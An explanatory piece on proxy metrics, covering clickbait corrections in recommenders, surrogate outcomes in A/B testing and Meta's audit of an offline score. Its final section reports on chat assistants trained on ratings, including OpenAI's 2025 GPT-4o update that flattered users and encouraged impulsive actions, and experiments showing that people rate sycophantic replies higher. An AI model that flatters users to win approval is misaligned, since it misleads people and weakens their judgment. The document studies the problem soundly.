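Wang and colleagues tested the method on two public logs, one from TikTok and one, called Adressa, from a Norwegian news site. They built it on MMGCN, an existing recommender model that can combine text, sound and images.

| | TikTok | Adressa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users | 18,855 | 31,123 |
| Items | 34,756 | 4,895 |
| Clicks | 1,493,532 | 1,437,540 |
| Clicks counted as likes | 589,008 (39%) | 998,612 (69%) |
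| Exposure features | Caption | Title and description |
| Content features | Sound and video | Article text |

On TikTok, a like meant that the user gave a thumbs-up, saved the video as a favourite or watched it to the end. On Adressa, it meant that the user spent more than 30 seconds on the article, which is a weak sign of satisfaction. The new method never used these likes in training. For each user, the researchers held back a random tenth of the clicks, all of them liked, and checked how high each model ranked those items.

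Their main measure, NDCG@10, is higher when a model puts held-back items nearer the top of its first ten. If a user has one such item, the score is 1 if the model ranks it first, 0.63 if second, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if lower.

| Method | TikTok, NDCG@10 | Adressa, NDCG@10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training on clicks | 0.0333 | 0.0817 |
| Content features only | 0.0339 | 0.0780 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.0314 | 0.0663 |
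| Training on liked clicks only | 0.0294 | 0.0799 |
| Ordinary training, re-ranked by share of likes | 0.0367 | 0.0831 |
| Headline subtraction | 0.0370 | 0.0878 |

The subtraction method improved on ordinary training by 11% on TikTok and 7% on Adressa. In absolute terms, it gained about one held-back item per 77 ten-item lists on TikTok and one per 32 on Adressa.

Ignoring headlines altogether worked less well. Headlines contain bait, but they also carry information about what people want to read. On TikTok, the content-only model did slightly better by this measure than the model trained the ordinary way, but slightly worse at getting held-back items into the top ten at all. On Adressa, it did worse by every measure.

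Propensity weighting did worse than ordinary training on both logs. But the researchers had to estimate the propensities, and the weighted model was still trained to predict clicks. The test may also have put weighting at a disadvantage, because the held-out items came from the same skewed exposure as the training data.

The re-ranking method nearly matched the subtraction method on TikTok. It takes the top 20 items from the ordinary model and moves up those with a high ratio of likes to clicks. The researchers calculated that ratio from the whole dataset, including the held-back likes, which gave this simple method an unfair advantage. It also needs feedback that the subtraction method does not need.

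### Where the improvement came from

Wang and colleagues also ranked items with the jointly trained model before the subtraction, when the headline factor still counted in full. On TikTok, NDCG@20, which covers the first twenty items, rose from 0.0430 to 0.0461 with joint training and to 0.0476 with the subtraction. On Adressa, it rose from 0.1059 to 0.1122 and then to 0.1133. Joint training therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain on TikTok and 85% on Adressa.

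The researchers then tried adding the two parts of the model instead of multiplying them. If g is the headline's contribution, the subtraction gives

(s + g) − (c + g) = s − c

and the headline part drops out of the ranking completely. On Adressa, two versions of this kind reached an NDCG@10 of 0.0889 and 0.0877, compared with 0.0878 for the product. A third, which put no limit on the headline's contribution, managed only 0.0598. It seems to help to give the headline's appeal a place of its own during training, so that the item score doesn't have to account for it. A site could then discard the headline part when it ranks items, which is simpler than the published formula and avoids its preference for attractive headlines among good matches.

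### Whether the test measures less clickbait

A correction for clickbait should help a model recommend items that users liked and avoid items that disappointed them. The experiment by Wang and colleagues measures only the first. They put disappointing clicks in the training and validation data, and they left items a user had clicked in training out of that user's rankings. Most items known to have disappointed a user therefore couldn't be recommended to that user, and any that were recommended counted the same as other misses. A model that had become better at predicting every kind of click might have scored just as well.

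The held-back clicks were also on items the old recommender had chosen to show. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that items with attractive headlines were more likely to enter the test, because more people clicked on them. This could make the method look worse than it is, since the method demotes some of those items. The test also gives the method no credit for recommending an article with a dull headline that users would have liked but never opened.

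The results on Adressa provide some more direct evidence. The method recommended fewer articles where likes made up 60% of clicks or less, and more where they made up at least 80%. Its lead over ordinary training also grew sharply when the researchers removed more than 40% of the articles, starting with those that had the highest ratio of likes to clicks. However, likes here are based on reading time, so a shift towards longer articles could produce part of this pattern.

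The researchers also made fake items by replacing a real item's headline with one drawn at random from other items with few likes per click. Their method ranked the fakes further below the originals than ordinary training did. But a random headline is usually about a different subject, which may not interest the user. The formula also ranks a good match lower if its headline is unappealing, so the result doesn't show that the model can recognise clickbait.

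The causal graph is an assumption. Content can affect a click only through what readers already know or guess about it, such as the category and the uploader, two examples Wang and colleagues mention. Exposure and content are also hard to separate on TikTok, where the cover image may be a frame of the video and so count as content. The subtraction would then not remove the picture's appeal.

Hidden common causes are another difficulty. According to *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016), natural direct and indirect effects can be recovered from data under four conditions. The first three are that the recorded variables account for all confounding between cause and outcome, between cause and mediator, and between mediator and outcome. The fourth concerns outcomes under one value of the cause and mediators under another, which no experiment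 can observe together. A recommender's log could easily violate the first condition. If the old system put attractive headlines at the top of the page, the headline part of the model would include the effect of their position.

Wang and colleagues ran no live experiment, so nobody knows whether their users would have been more satisfied.

### Related corrections and a live test

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2020) applies the same subtraction to popular items. The method ranks each user's items by (match − c) × popularity factor, where c is a constant that the engineers tune. The full formula also contains a factor for how readily the user interacts with anything, but this is the same for all of a user's items and doesn't affect their order.

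The choice of c can change which item ranks first. If the factors in the earlier table stood for popularity, B would overtake A once c exceeded 1.2. At c = 3, both items would have negative scores, and being unpopular would be an advantage. Wei and colleagues tested the method on interactions they had resampled so that every item appeared equally often. This removed the advantage of popular items, whereas Wang and colleagues left the advantage of attractive headlines in their test.

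Another approach, from *Don't Click the Bait* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compares the headline with a second title generated from the article's abstract. The paper gives the example of a story headed "McDonald's to stop serving the Big Mac", which was about a single outlet in Paris. The model learns to represent the two titles of one article similarly and those of different articles differently. On a small version of the MIND log, it reached an AUC of 68.89%, compared with 67.96% for the best earlier model. But AUC here measures how well the model predicts clicks. If some of the clicks in the log went to misleading headlines, a model that predicts them better could recommend more clickbait.

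The most useful evidence comes from the Czech web company Seznam.cz, which tested four corrections on live users. Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, in *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System*, a 2025 workshop paper, start with a language model trained on titles that people had labelled. It gives each title a clickbait score from 0 to 1, which the corrections use in different ways:

- *Post-processing* multiplies an item's ranking score by a factor that falls from nearly 1 at a clickbait score of 0.1 to about 0.4 at 0.5.
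- The *shallow tower* puts the clickbait score into a small side branch during training, adds the branch's output to the main prediction, and sets the clickbait score to zero when ranking.
- The *auxiliary task* penalises the model in training for predicting high click rates for clickbait.
- *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a trained model with a similar penalty, using articles sampled from the catalogue.

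| Change against the ordinary system | Heavy clickbait shown | Clicks | Time spent | Clicks followed by leaving at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Post-processing | −77.9% | −2.9% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
| Shallow tower | −12.1% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −0.3% |
| Auxiliary task | −81.4% | −14.7% | +2.2% | −13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | −43.5% | −14.6% | −3.2% | −6.1% |

The shallow tower is the approach most similar to the additive version of Wang and colleagues' method. It improved most measures only slightly, and it gave the engineers no way to control how strongly it suppressed clickbait. Blahut and colleagues preferred post-processing, which removed most of the heavy clickbait with a small loss of clicks and was easy to adjust. It relied on the labelled titles, so it wouldn't work for a site that has only click data.

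With the auxiliary task, users clicked far less but spent more time reading, and fewer of their clicks led to an immediate exit, so whether the task helped depends heavily on the measure. The company didn't report asking users whether they were more satisfied. Blahut and colleagues also found that some clickbait titles lead to articles that hold readers' interest, so penalising a title can bury a good article. Like other A/B tests, these couldn't measure whether publishers would adapt, in this case by writing fewer clickbait titles.

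Reducing clickbait doesn't always lower the click rate. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on Japan's most popular news app, where low-quality articles often got many clicks but fewer people read them to the end. When the app restricted personalised recommendations to high-quality articles, the click rate and sales both rose. The results may differ from Seznam.cz's because the app selected articles by quality, whereas Seznam.cz penalised the wording of titles.

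### Detecting clickbait with language models

A site without Seznam.cz's labelled titles could use a general language model to judge headlines. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) describes this as a convenient starting point but concludes that the best results still require specialised training. It reports that GPT models struggled to judge clickbait reliably from a headline and a prompt. This line of work began with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so the finding may understate what current models can do.

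Specialised detectors can do well on labelled collections. *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and Urban, 2026) combines a language model's representation of the text with measures of its wording and reports an F1 score of 91%. The F1 score is an average of the share of clickbait that the detector catches and the share of its warnings that are correct.

The share of a detector's warnings that are correct depends on how common clickbait is. Suppose a detector catches 91% of clickbait and wrongly flags 9% of other headlines. If half of all headlines are clickbait, 91% of its warnings are correct. If only a tenth are, 1,000 headlines produce 91 correct warnings and 81 false ones, so only about 53% are correct. A site that demoted every flagged article would then demote almost as many with honest headlines as with misleading ones.

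ClickGuard is a browser extension, so it does not change the ranking. It warns users about suspected clickbait before and after they open an article, and offers a one- or two-sentence summary, or "spoiler". Readers who see the fact missing from the headline before clicking no longer have to click to learn it. If a news site put such summaries beside its headlines, it might also learn more from the remaining clicks about who wants to read the article.

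Platforms continue to act against clickbait. In February 2026, Google released an update to reduce sensational content and clickbait in Discover, its feed of recommended articles, and wrote that people in its own tests found the feed more useful and worthwhile (Google, 2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X uses its language model Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing programme.

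Click data and headline detectors both leave out the reader's own judgment. Li and colleagues found in a seven-day A/B test that reported satisfaction and watch time both rose when Kuaishou added its sparse questionnaire answers to training.

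## Building and testing a better proxy

In Kuaishou's seven-day test, viewers reported more satisfaction, but the test was too short to show whether they would still be using the app months later. A company that can't wait that long needs a *surrogate*, an early or cheap measurement that predicts the effect on an outcome that comes later or costs more to measure. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Its typical case is a company that tests a new ranking for seven days and wants to know how it will affect the number of daily users six months later.

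### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard condition for a surrogate in 1989, with clinical trials in mind. Let A be the version a person gets, S the surrogate and Y the long-term outcome. Prentice's criterion is

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

This means once we know S, knowing A doesn't improve the prediction of Y. People with the same value of the surrogate must have the same average long-run outcome, whichever version they got.

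Suppose the news site spends a week testing headlines that tease more against its usual ones, with 1,000 readers in each group. The surrogate is whether a reader clicks, and the long-term outcome is whether the reader returns the following month. With the usual headlines, 60% of readers who click return, compared with 30% of those who don't. If the criterion held, the same rates would apply to the teasing headlines, and 100 extra clickers would mean 30 more returning readers.

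| | Usual headlines | Teasing headlines, forecast | Teasing headlines, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Readers who click | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Clickers who return | 120 (60%) | 180 (60%) | 135 (45%) |
| Other readers who return | 240 (30%) | 210 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| Share of all readers who return | 36.0% | 39.0% | 34.5% |

In both groups, readers who click are more likely to return than readers who don't, yet the change that increased clicks reduced returns. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, and it has happened in medicine too. Doctors once prescribed two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because they expected the drugs to save lives. When a trial tested them in the late 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

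*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways the criterion can fail. A hidden trait may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment may affect the outcome other than through the surrogate.

Both could be at work here. Suppose that clicking doesn't make anyone return, and that clickers return more often only because they are more loyal to the site. If the 100 extra clickers are typical of the readers who used to ignore the headlines, 30 of them will return, as they would have anyway. The total would then stay at 36%, three points below the forecast because of confounding. The remaining 1.5 points would come from the new headlines driving away 15 readers who would otherwise have returned, perhaps because the articles disappointed them. Randomising the headlines removes neither error, because the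 site did not randomise who clicked.

The editors could find the problem by waiting a month and comparing return rates directly, but they would need many more readers than they need to compare clicks. A rise in clicks from 20% to 30% is obvious with 1,000 readers per group. The site would need about 16,000 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in returns from 36% to 34.5%.

### How often early results reverse

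Most of the workshop's participants did not think such reversals happen often. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft paper that found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. But the participants named a few kinds of change for which reversals are more common, including changes to signals of content quality or relevance, the kind a site would make to reduce clickbait.

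| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off some quality signals for a random group of users | Activity higher after one month, with about 0.4% more impressions | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

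In the first case, most of the impact came from switching off Facebook's signals against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to show ads. If Facebook had judged those protections by activity after a month, it would have concluded that they were a mistake.

The evidence that reversals are rare is subject to selection bias, because companies usually stop a test early if the effect is large and reserve long tests for the changes they consider most important. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

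*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts made from 14 days of data with the effects measured on day 63, for 1,098 versions in 200 Netflix tests. The forecasts used an *auto-surrogate*, an early reading of the same outcome the company cares about later. They led to the same statistical conclusions as the day-63 measurements about 95% of the time.

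However, the early data identified only 65% to 79% of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Both findings can be true if most versions have no clear effect. If the 63-day results supported launching 100 of 1,000 versions and the early data missed 30 of them, the early and 63-day conclusions could still agree on 97% of versions. Sixty-three days is also short compared with the two years over which Facebook's result reversed.

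Workshop participants still found it hard to improve on an auto-surrogate. It works less well for rare events such as holiday bookings, or when a change raises revenue now but lowers it later.

### The surrogate index

When no single early measurement is good enough, a company can combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, define the index as the long-term outcome that a model predicts from a person's early outcomes. An analyst uses it in four steps:

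1. Find past records that contain both the early outcomes and the long-term one.
2. Fit a model to those records that predicts the long-term outcome from the early outcomes and from what was known about each person beforehand.
3. Run a short experiment and use the model to predict the long-term outcome of everyone in it.
4. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group.

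The result equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out:

- *unconfoundedness*: assignment to the two versions was random, at least among people with the same recorded traits;
- *surrogacy*: the early outcomes together satisfy Prentice's criterion, given those traits;
- *comparability*: the early outcomes predict the long-term one in the same way in the experiment as in the past records.

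The news site could build an index by separating clickers who read the article from those who leave immediately. Suppose past records give the return rates in the second column below.

| Reader's behaviour | Share who return, past records | Usual headlines | Teasing headlines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clicks and reads | 70% | 160 | 150 |
| Clicks and leaves at once | 20% | 40 | 150 |
| Does not click | 30% | 800 | 700 |
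| Predicted number who return | | 360 | 345 |

The index now correctly forecasts the fall from 36.0% to 34.5%. The teasing headlines attracted 100 more clickers, but ten fewer people read the article. I chose the numbers so that all three assumptions hold. If the headlines also annoyed people who read to the end, those readers would return less than 70% of the time and the index's forecast would be too high.

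Adding more early outcomes makes it more plausible that the index captures every route by which a change affects returns, but it doesn't remove confounding. People who read to the end may return because they were already loyal. A change that keeps other people on the page would then raise the index without affecting returns. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that varied the number of advertisements. Methods based on ordinary records, including some with many control variables, often misestimated the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

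The index has worked well elsewhere. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training experiment in California and found that they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment from the first six quarters of employment data, instead of waiting nine years. The standard error would also have been 35% smaller, because the index leaves out variation in later employment that the early outcomes don't predict. The smaller standard error can mislead, though, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the index's assumptions are wrong.

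*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index on discounts for digital subscribers to the *Boston Globe*. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue the newspaper actually received over 18 months. Choosing discounts to maximise early revenue did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice, so the same early data were more useful as inputs to a forecast than as a target.

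### Choosing proxies from past experiments

A company that has run many A/B tests can use them to judge a proxy. Each test provides an estimated effect on the proxy and another on the long-term goal, and for a good proxy the two have tended to move together across tests. Because each test assigned people at random, loyal readers don't systematically end up in one group. The workshop's participants preferred this approach to an index built from ordinary records, though few companies have enough long tests to use it.

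Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, worked with 307 A/B tests of a large recommender. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the goal, which works out as

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the goal. The noise is the part of the measured effect that comes from chance differences between the groups.

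The best proxy can depend on the size of the test. Suppose survey answers have r = 0.8 and a variance ratio of 8, while reading time has r = 0.5 and a ratio of 1. The quality of the survey answers is then 0.8/3 = 0.27, and that of reading time is 0.5/√2 = 0.35. With eight times as many users, both ratios are divided by eight, and the survey answers become the better proxy, with a quality of 0.57 compared with 0.47 for reading time.

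Estimating r is difficult because the same chance differences between groups affect both measurements. If one group happens to contain more loyal readers, it will have more clicks and more return visits even if the two versions are identical. Over many tests, these differences make the estimated effects correlated.

A simulated example from Tripuraneni and colleagues shows how large the distortion can be. The true effects on the proxy and the goal each have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2. The noise in each measurement has a variance of 0.02, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.7. Then

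- the covariance of the estimated effects is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.016;
- the variance of each is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03;
- their correlation is 0.016 / 0.03 = 0.53.

The noise makes a weak proxy look fairly good. With the same noise, even a proxy whose true effects were uncorrelated with the goal's would show a correlation of 0.47. The researchers call their example exaggerated, but they found noise correlations of about 0.6 for many real proxies.

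Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* that the bias depends on the number of users in each test, so collecting more tests of the same size doesn't reduce it. With ten times as many users per test, the apparent correlation in the example would fall from 0.53 to 0.28.

Analysts can also remove the shared noise by randomly splitting each test's users into two halves. They measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on returns in the other, so the noise in the two measurements is independent. On average, the covariance between these effects is the true 0.002. The covariance between the click effects in the two halves likewise gives the true variance of 0.01, and the same method works for returns. The true correlation is then 0.002/0.01 = 0.2.

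Tripuraneni and colleagues corrected for the noise in a different way, then combined three measures into one proxy. In tests they had held back, the proxy had a quality of 0.30, a modest gain over the best single measure (0.26) and an earlier way of combining them (0.28).

A proxy's track record applies only to changes like those it was tested on. A workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement at seven days and at sixty. If its engineers then start sending everyone a notification on the seventh day, seven-day engagement will rise without the user habit that used to accompany it. This is another case of Goodhart's law, in which the company's own staff adapt to the metric.

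Some companies can measure the long-term goal in every test, but the measurement is too noisy to detect ordinary effects. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) recommends a weighted combination of the goal and the proxy that gives the proxy more weight if effects on the proxy have closely followed effects on the goal.

### Reading time, site visits and surveys

YouTube and Facebook adopted reading time as a correction for clicks, but it favours long or slow-moving content. It is therefore safer as one input to an index, as in the news site's example, than as the target. In *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that a policy trained only on clicks or time spent may perform poorly on the outcome a company wants.

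In online advertising, visits to a company's website have been a better proxy for purchases than ad clicks. Brian Dalessandro, Rod Hook, Claudia Perlich and Foster Provost studied 58 campaigns in which purchases were too rare to train good models. People who clicked on ads did not resemble buyers, so models trained on clicks were poor at finding buyers. Models trained on site visits predicted purchases very well.

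This success is in predicting who will buy, which doesn't show whom an ad will persuade. A model trained on site visits can still fail to separate existing interest from the effect of the ad, as with the Facebook advertising data.

Platforms can get closer to satisfaction with *item-level surveys*, which ask about a single post or video. Each answer is tied to one user and one item, so a model can learn to predict answers for other user-item pairs, and the platform can use those predictions in ranking. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2024 workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which found that signals of content quality tend to go with lower predicted engagement but can increase long-term retention.

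Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for Facebook's short videos. Every day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied, then trains a model to predict them.

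Press reports give different figures for how much this helped. Social Media Today reported that "alignment" with users' interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%. *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports a precision of 48.3% for the older signals and 63.2% for the new model. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. The figure above 70% probably refers to a different measure.

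On that reading, users agreed about half the time when the older signals indicated that a video matched their interests. This doesn't mean half of all Reels suited their viewers. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Meta also claimed better retention, which would be stronger evidence of a benefit to users than better predictions of survey answers.

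Even so, a video can match someone's interests and still leave them feeling they wasted their time. Meta lists other remaining problems, including bias in who receives the survey and weaker recommendations for people with little history on the platform.

### Combining a few answers with many clicks

Because survey answers are scarce, Meta kept its main model, which learns from many kinds of behaviour, and trained only a small extra layer on the answers. A small layer has fewer numbers to estimate, so it can learn from less data.

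Analysts can combine the two kinds of data in a similar way when they want to estimate average satisfaction. They predict an answer for everybody from recorded behaviour, then use the real answers to correct the predictions:

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [ q̂(x, s) + (o / p) × (r − q̂(x, s)) ]

Here q̂ is the predicted survey answer for a reader with traits x and behaviour s, such as reading time. The actual answer is r, o is 1 if the reader answered and 0 if not, and p is the probability of answering. The formula has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with answering a survey in place of seeing a headline.

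Suppose 10,000 readers click on an article; 6,000 stay to read and 4,000 leave at once. An old model predicts that 80% of the first group and 30% of the second were satisfied. The site asks 500 randomly chosen readers whether they were satisfied, and all of them answer.

- The average prediction for all 10,000 readers is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.
- By chance, 320 of the 500 had stayed and 180 had left, so the model predicts 256 + 54 = 310 satisfied readers among them.
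- Only 270 say they were satisfied, a shortfall of 40 in 500, or 8 percentage points.
- The corrected estimate is 60% − 8% = 52%.

The survey alone would give 270/500 = 54%, which is too high because the sample happened to include too many people who stayed. The old model alone would give 60%. In this example, the combined method is about as precise as a survey with 30% more answers. The benefit would be larger if reading time predicted satisfaction better.

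Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, develop estimators for experiments that use both early measurements and real outcomes. The early measurements make the estimate more precise, while the real outcomes keep it centred on the right quantity. The estimators do not require Prentice's criterion, which Kallus and Mao believe almost always fails in practice.

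Takehi and colleagues use the same correction to train a policy from old logs, adding the propensity weights that counterfactual evaluation requires. Their method outperformed existing ones on simulated and real data. They also found that giving clicks and similar signals some weight during training can help even when only the scarce outcome matters, because the plentiful data reduce noise more than they add bias.

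All of this depends on which users answer the survey. Takehi and colleagues assume that the probability of answering depends only on what the system has recorded about the user and the situation. If disappointed readers close the page before the question appears, the answers will be too favourable, and we won't be able to detect this bias from the clicks or from a longer survey.

### Meta's audit of an offline score

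A company can test a proxy by using it to forecast the results of experiments before they run, then counting how often the forecasts were right. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this for a chat assistant at Meta. Each live test there takes seven days, so the company wanted to know which new versions of the assistant were worth testing.

The forecast starts with a classifier, a model trained on past conversations to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours. Each candidate version of the assistant writes replies for 4,832 fixed test cases, and the classifier scores the replies. The raw score is the difference between the candidate's average score and the current version's.

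A second step turns this into a forecast of the seven-day change in engagement by adding up four weighted features. These include the raw score and the candidate's *tier*, which records whether the model's capability class is higher than, lower than or the same as the current model's. The researchers fixed the weights before the experiments in the main test began.

The audit covers 489 comparisons from 27 experiments, but the team had used some of this data to develop the method. The main test uses the 113 comparisons in the last eight experiments. A forecast counts as a call if its uncertainty interval excludes zero, and the call is correct if the experiment finds a significant effect in the same direction.

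| | Raw score | Combined forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calls | 72 | 75 |
| Correct calls | 24 | 58 |
| Calls in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| F1, all 113 comparisons | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| F1, 35 comparisons between tiers | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| F1, 78 comparisons within a tier | 63.0% | 66.7% |

The combined forecast correctly predicted 58 of the 68 significant effects found in the experiments, or 85%. It predicted 75 effects in total, so 77% of its predictions were correct. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%.

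Nearly all of the improvement comes from comparisons between tiers, where the raw score was usually wrong. In an earlier group of 90 comparisons, the raw score was wrong about all 22 comparisons between tiers, while a version of the forecast that used only the tier, with the full forecast's uncertainty intervals, reached an F1 score of 97.8%. The tier is known before the assistant writes any replies, so much of the correction doesn't depend on how users respond to conversations.

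The 3.7-point gain within a tier could be due to chance, since it ranged from 0 to 11.1 points when the researchers repeatedly resampled the experiments. Yet Meta uses the forecast mainly to choose between versions of one model and between sets of instructions for it, which usually means comparing candidates within a tier. For that purpose, 66.7% is a better guide to the forecast's accuracy than 81.1%.

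The forecasts came before the experiments, but the researchers chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the results. The audit is still a more demanding test than most proxies receive. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the combined forecast had an F1 score of 72.4%, compared with 46.7% for the best of five other offline evaluators in use at the company.

Even a perfect score would show only that the forecast predicts engagement. Li and colleagues warn that engagement is not user welfare, and that their six-hour label is the same whether a user returns because the assistant helped or because it didn't. They recommend using the forecast to decide which candidates to test first, and using experiments and human review to decide what to launch. A candidate that would help people without bringing them back sooner could still go untested, and an audit of completed experiments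 can't show how often that happens.

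## Ratings and return visits as targets for chat assistants

Meta used predicted return visits to decide which versions of its assistant to test. Developers also train assistants on people's reactions. This optimises the proxy more strongly than using a forecast to choose between finished versions, because training changes the assistant in whatever direction raises its score.

### How ratings train an assistant

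The usual method has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score r.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model's scores are linked to people's choices by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

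Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Training a chat assistant with a reward model relies on two proxies. The rater's choice stands in for the intended goal, such as correct and useful advice, and the reward model's score stands in for the rater's choice. Developers can detect errors in the score by collecting new choices and comparing them with the model's predictions. This comparison won't reveal errors in the choices, because a reward model that predicts approval perfectly will also give high scores to wrong answers that people like. Training favors answers that benefit from either kind of error, just as ranking articles by clicks favors articles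 that attract clicks without satisfying readers.

Companies can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in their products. This feedback is free, but users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may be less able to judge the response than a paid rater, who at least has time to check it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

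OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

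For example, suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and training scores each possible reply by its quality plus w times its predicted approval.

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Score, w = 0.2 | Score, w = 0.4 | Score, w = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

If w starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.2, the candid reply still wins when each team tests its change separately, but the flattering reply wins when both changes are combined.

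Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

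OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The problem with the favourable A/B result was what the test measured (thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use), not confounding. A model trained to get more thumbs-up could do well on these measures even if its advice had not improved. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

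The evidence against the thumbs signal itself is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the signal while keeping the other changes. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.

### How people rate flattering answers

Experiments that randomly assign answers give better evidence that flattering answers win more approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which most people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant that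 did one or the other.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more willing to return to the assistant for similar questions. But they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These last two effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

A company that trained on either quality ratings or return visits would therefore favour the endorsing assistant. However, the experiments had no neutral assistant, so the ratings can't separate people's liking for flattery from their dislike of criticism, which may have been stronger.

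In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic assistant or a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Those who used the sycophantic assistant felt more cared for and validated, but did not report getting significantly better information or practical advice.

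In a longer study, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant talked to it every other day for three weeks. After each conversation, people with the sycophantic assistant reported feeling better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. Yet they were less satisfied with their social lives over the three weeks (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), which ratings after each conversation would not have shown. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory.

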